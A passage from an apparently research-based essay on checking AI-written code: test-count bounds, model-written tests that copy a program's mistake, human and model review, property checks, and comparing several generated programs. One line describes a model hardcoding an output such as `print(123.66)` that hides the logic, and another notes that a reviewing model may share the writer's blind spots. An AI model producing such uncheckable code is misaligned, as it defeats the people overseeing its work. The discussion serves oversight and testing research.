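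In the coding-agent version of the missile experiment, Ron and colleagues admitted every program that passed 200 random tests. That supports only the claim that a program fails on fewer than 1.5% of inputs. Two of the faults in their experiment and the wholesaler's missing equals sign all lie below that limit:

| Fault | Failure rate | Chance of passing 200 tests | Clean tests needed to rule it out |
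|---|---|---|---|
| Worst missile program | 1.05% | 0.12 | About 285 |
| Missing equals sign in the wholesaler's script | 0.4% | 0.45 | About 750 |
| Wrong circle in the missile programs | 0.0419% | 0.92 | About 7,150 |

The bound also applies to direct answers, where 200 correct answers in a row suggest a failure rate below 1.5%. But with a program that stays the same, one order of exactly 100.00 euros shows whether the comparison sign is right, so it helps to choose some inputs instead of drawing them all at random. Ron and colleagues checked their own reference program this way, with 82 tests that covered the known boundary cases. Random tests are still useful because they help bound the rate of faults that nobody thought to test for.

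An agent that writes a new script for each request loses most of this advantage. If 200 separate scripts each handle one random order correctly, the result puts an upper bound of 1.5% on the average failure rate, just as it would for direct answers.

### Very reliable programs

Software that controls aircraft would need an impractical number of tests to show that it is reliable enough. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its average time to failure would be about ten billion hours, so testing a single copy would take more than a million years to produce one expected failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years.

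Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and can process them quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to the same standard takes 31.7 years for a system that receives one input an hour, 1.3 years for one input a day and 16 days for one input a month. They add that systems that receive inputs less often usually take longer to process each one, and that the tester must also check whether each answer is right.

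The wholesaler's script is close to this exception. At ten orders a second, it could complete 300,000 tests in a little over eight hours, enough to show a failure rate below one in 100,000. But checking the results would require 300,000 correct totals from an oracle, a trusted source of correct outputs. If the wholesaler already had a program that could serve as one, it would have little need for a new script. Trooskens and colleagues could check their programs' results only because their benchmark supplied the answers.

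A related calculation gives a more pessimistic picture. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what someone who starts with no knowledge of a program should conclude after it has run for a time t₀ without failing. The chance that it will run for a further time t without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

So there is a 50% chance of another equally long period without a failure. If we count orders instead of hours, a script that has handled 200 orders correctly has about a 2% chance of handling the next 10,000 without a mistake.

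This formula assumes that every program has some fault, however rare. By the formula, a program that passes 200 tests has a 0.02% chance of handling a million more inputs correctly, but 27 of the 48 admitted missile programs did so. Someone who knew that record could reasonably expect more from the next program of the same kind. Coding agents make such records easy to collect, because one model can write hundreds of programs for similar tasks. But Littlewood and Strigini warn that nobody has a good measure of how similar two programming tasks are, so it is hard to know when the record applies.

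### Tests that repeat the program's mistake

Developers often ask the model that wrote a program to write its tests too. If the model misreads the requirement as a discount that starts above 100 euros, it may write `goods > 100` in the script and then a test that expects an order of 100.00 to cost 100.00. The test passes, which makes the misreading look like a confirmed requirement.

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how much seeing the code first affects the tests a model writes. They had five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, write ten programs for each task in three public benchmarks. They kept only programs that ran normally but gave some wrong outputs, discarded those that failed more than half of the benchmark's own tests, and chose the hardest remaining fault for each task. They then asked the models for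 tests both in the same conversation, after the faulty program, and in a new conversation containing only the task description.

A test counted as finding the fault if the faulty program failed it and a correct program passed. Tests written after seeing the faulty program found about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written from the description alone. The difference was statistically significant for all five models and ranged from 8 to 18 percentage points. Asking a model to reason step by step or to check its own tests did not make up for having seen the code.

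Neither the share of lines run nor the number of tests explained the difference. Nearly all the test sets ran more than 90% of the program's lines, and the self-checking method produced the most tests but didn't find the most faults. A test of the wholesaler's script could also run every line, with one order of 50 euros and one of 150, without trying an order at the boundary.

The tests written from the description alone found more faults, even though they often ran fewer of the inputs on which the faulty and correct programs differed. Konstantinou and colleagues think this is probably because the other tests triggered the faulty behavior but specified the wrong expected result, although they did not directly measure whether the expected results were correct. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) supports this explanation. Model-written tests found at most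 about 30% of the faults, even when researchers supplied inputs known to trigger them and explicit descriptions of the intended behavior.

Starting a new conversation removes the influence of the faulty code, but the same model may misread the description the same way again. Konstantinou and colleagues didn't compare tests from a different model or a person, so their results don't show how many of the remaining 75% of faults went unnoticed for that reason. Both detection rates are also lower than they would be for ordinary mistakes, because the study selected difficult faults.

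Model-written tests can be wrong even when the program is right. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) reports that, of 100 invalid tests, 28% expected behavior nobody had requested and 15% were based on a misunderstanding of the function's logic. The paper's method, ConVerTest, generates programs and tests separately and keeps the tests on which they agree. This removes many tests that expect unrequested behavior, but it would also keep a test that misreads the task in the same way as the programs.

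A person can break this circle by supplying the expected results, or at least a precise description. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) reports that writing a correct specification still needs a human. The wholesaler might need only a list of five orders near the threshold, with totals that a clerk has worked out from the price list.

### Why a program is worth reading

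An interpreter computes the invoice total by following the wholesaler's script, so changing `>` to `>=` changes the total only for orders of 100.00. Written reasoning is less tightly connected to the answer, because the model samples the answer too and can depart from its own steps.

*Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues, 2025) reports cases in which models reasoned correctly about what a program would print but then misreported the answer. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Flash followed every step correctly to the string "aaayyyaba", then gave the answer as "aaayyyaab", so someone who checked only the reasoning would have found nothing wrong. By the published counts, such misreported answers made up about 8% of the failures that the researchers classified.

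The answer can also match the steps even though the model reached it in some other way. With a program, we know the code produced the output, but the code may explain very little. For example, a model could work out the total itself and write `print(123.66)`, which produces the output but contains no discount rule for a reader to check.

A successful run also doesn't show that the program solved the right problem. The script with the missing equals sign follows its rule exactly as written, and a search that stops at 1,000 correctly reports everything below 1,000. No interpreter checks the program against the request, so a reader has to.

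### How well people check code and reasoning

The closest comparison of text and code used pseudo-code, which looks like a program but doesn't run. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had 125 students each check ten solutions to school math problems. Some students read ordinary text. Others worked with text, pseudo-code or a diagram in an interactive display with colored variables and a summary of the problem.

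| Format | Correct verdicts | Exact wrong step found | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Interactive pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Interactive diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

Students judged solutions correctly more often with every interactive format than with ordinary text, but the differences among the interactive formats could be due to chance, as could the differences in time. The display therefore seems to have helped more than the pseudo-code did. The percentages are also a poor guide to everyday checking because nine of every ten solutions contained a planted error, so a student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, better than the average in any group.

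Professional reviewers might do better with real code, but experiments on them have mostly measured attention and opinions. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto et al., 2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all the code, but some passages had a label that attributed them to an AI tool and showed the supposed prompt. Participants looked at the labelled passages for longer, by up to 60% for the more complex code, but their eyes moved across them in the same way, which the researchers take as a sign of equal thoroughness. The files contained planted faults, but the researchers didn't measure how many the participants found.

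Fourteen of the 32 participants used the prompt in their review, either as background or as a requirement to check the code against. Only checking the code against the prompt could expose a misreading like the wholesaler's missing equals sign, because `goods > 100` looks sensible to someone who has not seen the discount rule.

Reviewers say they are stricter with AI-written code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners and found that 61.1% wanted more evidence before approving AI-written code. When doubts remained, 43.9% would block an AI-written change, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one. Experiments have found less difference. *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (2026) randomly varied whether a note said that the author had used AI, and found that the author's seniority biased the reviews but the AI note did not. Rahman and colleagues describe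 an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a revision. The evidence did not support an effect of the authorship label, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex.

That last result favors short scripts, which agents often write. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) found that AI-written code is generally simpler and more repetitive than people's code but contains more high-risk security flaws. Simple code is easier to follow, but a reader can still miss omissions. *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (Spinellis) cites research on automation bias, people's tendency to trust automated systems too readily. This bias makes them more likely to accept wrong suggestions and less likely to notice an omission, such as a missing test.

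Giving reviewers an AI-written review doesn't necessarily help. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which such reviews increased the number of minor problems that expert developers found, but not the number of serious ones. The reviews didn't save the experts time or make them more confident.

Records from one company are somewhat reassuring about everyday review. If reviewers were missing more faults in AI-written changes, developers should have to repair those changes more often. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) reports that repairs followed AI-written changes within a week 5.3 percentage points more often than they followed the same developers' other changes. But new features also followed 4.8 points more often, so the developers were probably just busier. The comparison is coarse and counts only faults that somebody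 noticed within days, so it would miss an error that overcharged forty customers who never complained.

None of this gives a reliable detection rate for people reading code that a model actually wrote, and *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) lists reviewers' automation bias as a subject for future controlled studies. It is also unclear how often people read the code. In early 2025, 75% of the experienced developers in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) said they read every line of AI-written code. Many agent-written changes in public repositories have no review comments, but *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) notes that someone may have read and approved them without commenting.

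Reading generated code is most practical when the program is fixed. A clerk can study one four-line script that will handle 200 orders, but would struggle to study a separate script for each order.

### A model as the reader

A second model could read all 200 scripts, but to do this well it must correctly predict what code does, including on unusual inputs. Abdollahi and colleagues tested four models from mid-2025 on 427 programs, each with five ordinary inputs, five at the edges of what the program allows, and two invalid ones. The models predicted the outcome correctly in 85% to 98% of cases, depending on the model and the type of input.

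According to the published counts, the models were wrong on about 6% of ordinary inputs and 11% of edge inputs. Faults such as the missing equals sign also cause errors on edge inputs, so the models read code least reliably where an overseer most needs them to be right. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 misread a loop that counts down from −11 and should stop at 0. Python skips this loop because counting down from −11 never reaches 0, but the model listed eleven steps from −11 up to −1.

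Nearly half of the failures involved calculations, including conversions between number types. When given the correct result of the calculation it had got wrong, the model fixed 58% of these failures. It sometimes failed to use the result or made a new mistake. Current models may do better, but an overseer who can run a program has little reason to have any model predict its output.

A model reader would be more useful for judging whether the program does what the customer asked. Models make mistakes here too, and *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that they systematically tend to find fault with correct code. False alarms take time to check, and a reviewer who sees many of them may start to ignore warnings about real faults.

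The reviewing model may also have the same blind spots as the model that wrote the code, as Ghanem's equation describes. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) raises the same concern but couldn't test it, because public records rarely show which models were used or which faults the code contained. It suggests planting known faults and comparing reviewers that use the same model that wrote the code, a related model or an independent one.

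### Checks that need no known answers

Some automatic checks don't need a known correct answer for each test. Static analysis examines code without running it and looks for patterns that usually indicate a problem, such as an undefined variable. *Can AI find and repair insecure code?* used several such scanners to screen 2,315 pieces of code from developers' conversations with an AI model, then confirmed 56 security flaws by hand. That count excludes any flaws the scanners missed. A similar check can compare package names with an approved list before an agent installs anything. Scanners would not flag `goods > 100`, even where it is the wrong condition, because it is valid code that some programs need.

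A property check tests a rule that every output must satisfy. For example, an invoice for a nonempty order must be more than 0 euros and no more than the price of the goods, and 200 orders must produce 200 invoices. These rules would catch a script that reads the wrong field and bills everyone 0 euros, or an agent that leaves out seven orders. They also work on direct answers, but a tester can run a script on 100,000 generated orders and check the results before it bills any customer. But the invoice for 100.00 passes, because it charges exactly the price of the goods.

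Formal proof establishes that a program satisfies a precise specification on every possible input, so the limit of 3/n doesn't apply. Littlewood and Strigini saw two problems with relying on proofs for critical systems. A proof may contain a mistake, though they expected better techniques to make this less likely. The deeper problem is that a proof concerns a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match reality. For example, a proof wouldn't reveal a mistake in the wholesaler's price list, or that the shell removes a backslash from the script before it runs.

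Comparing several separately written programs requires no specification beyond the original request. Ron and colleagues mention work by Valentin and colleagues, who argue that disagreement among a model's programs can signal error when no oracle is available. How well this works depends on how often the model makes the mistake. Suppose it writes five scripts, and every script with the misreading charges 100.00 for the same order:

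| Chance that a script has the mistake | All five agree on the right total | The scripts disagree | All five agree on the wrong total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59% | 41% | Almost 0% |
| 50% | 3% | 94% | 3% |
| 95% | Almost 0% | 23% | 77% |

Disagreement between scripts is a good warning of mistakes the model makes about half the time. When the model nearly always makes the same mistake, the scripts usually agree, which makes the wrong total look more trustworthy.

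The wrong circle in the missile programs was a favorable case for comparing programs, because roughly 18 of the 48 had it. Ten programs picked at random from the 48 would have a greater than 99% chance of including some with the mistake and some without it. Running those ten on 10,000 random inputs would then expose the mistake about 98% of the time, with no correct answers prepared in advance. A person would need to resolve only about four inputs on which the programs disagreed because of the wrong circle, instead of obtaining the 7,150 correct answers that ordinary random testing requires. A majority vote would have settled those disagreements, but sometimes wrongly. When there is time to ask someone, it is therefore safer to treat a disagreement as a warning than to settle it by vote.

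### Finding a fault once

Suppose a clerk recalculates 100 randomly chosen invoices each month. If 0.4% of invoices are wrong, the clerk has a 33% chance of finding a wrong one in any month and will take about three months on average to find one. By then, about 120 customers will have received a wrong invoice.

These figures are the same for the faulty script and for a model that answers directly and makes random errors, but finding a wrong invoice is much more useful with the script. The clerk can correct the line, search the records for every order of exactly 100.00, and repay the other customers. With direct answers, the clerk has found one of the 120 wrong invoices, has little idea where the others are, and can expect another 40 next month.

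This assumes that the clerk knows the discount rule. A clerk who also thinks the discount starts above 100 will approve the script's wrong invoices no matter how many they check, and the repetition will mainly make the error look normal. The same clerk would still catch most of a model's scattered arithmetic slips. Repeatable faults are therefore easier to oversee when the person checking has an independent and correct understanding of the task.

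Testing tends to find common faults first, so even successful corrections leave rarer faults that take longer to find. In one set of test data that Butler and Finelli reproduce, two corrections cut a program's failure rate from 98% of inputs to 0.26%, but the next three only reduced it to 0.08%. Littlewood and Strigini add that a correction can introduce a new fault, so the program's earlier clean record no longer fully applies. With a saved script, the tester can at least rerun all the old tests within minutes.

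When an agent writes new code for each request, correcting one script doesn't correct later ones. The wholesaler can add "including orders of exactly 100.00" to the instructions, but one correct script afterwards doesn't prove that the change worked, whereas one test of that order would be enough for a fixed program. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of new scripts still mishandle the order, the wholesaler would have to generate about 60 scripts and find that all of them handle it correctly.
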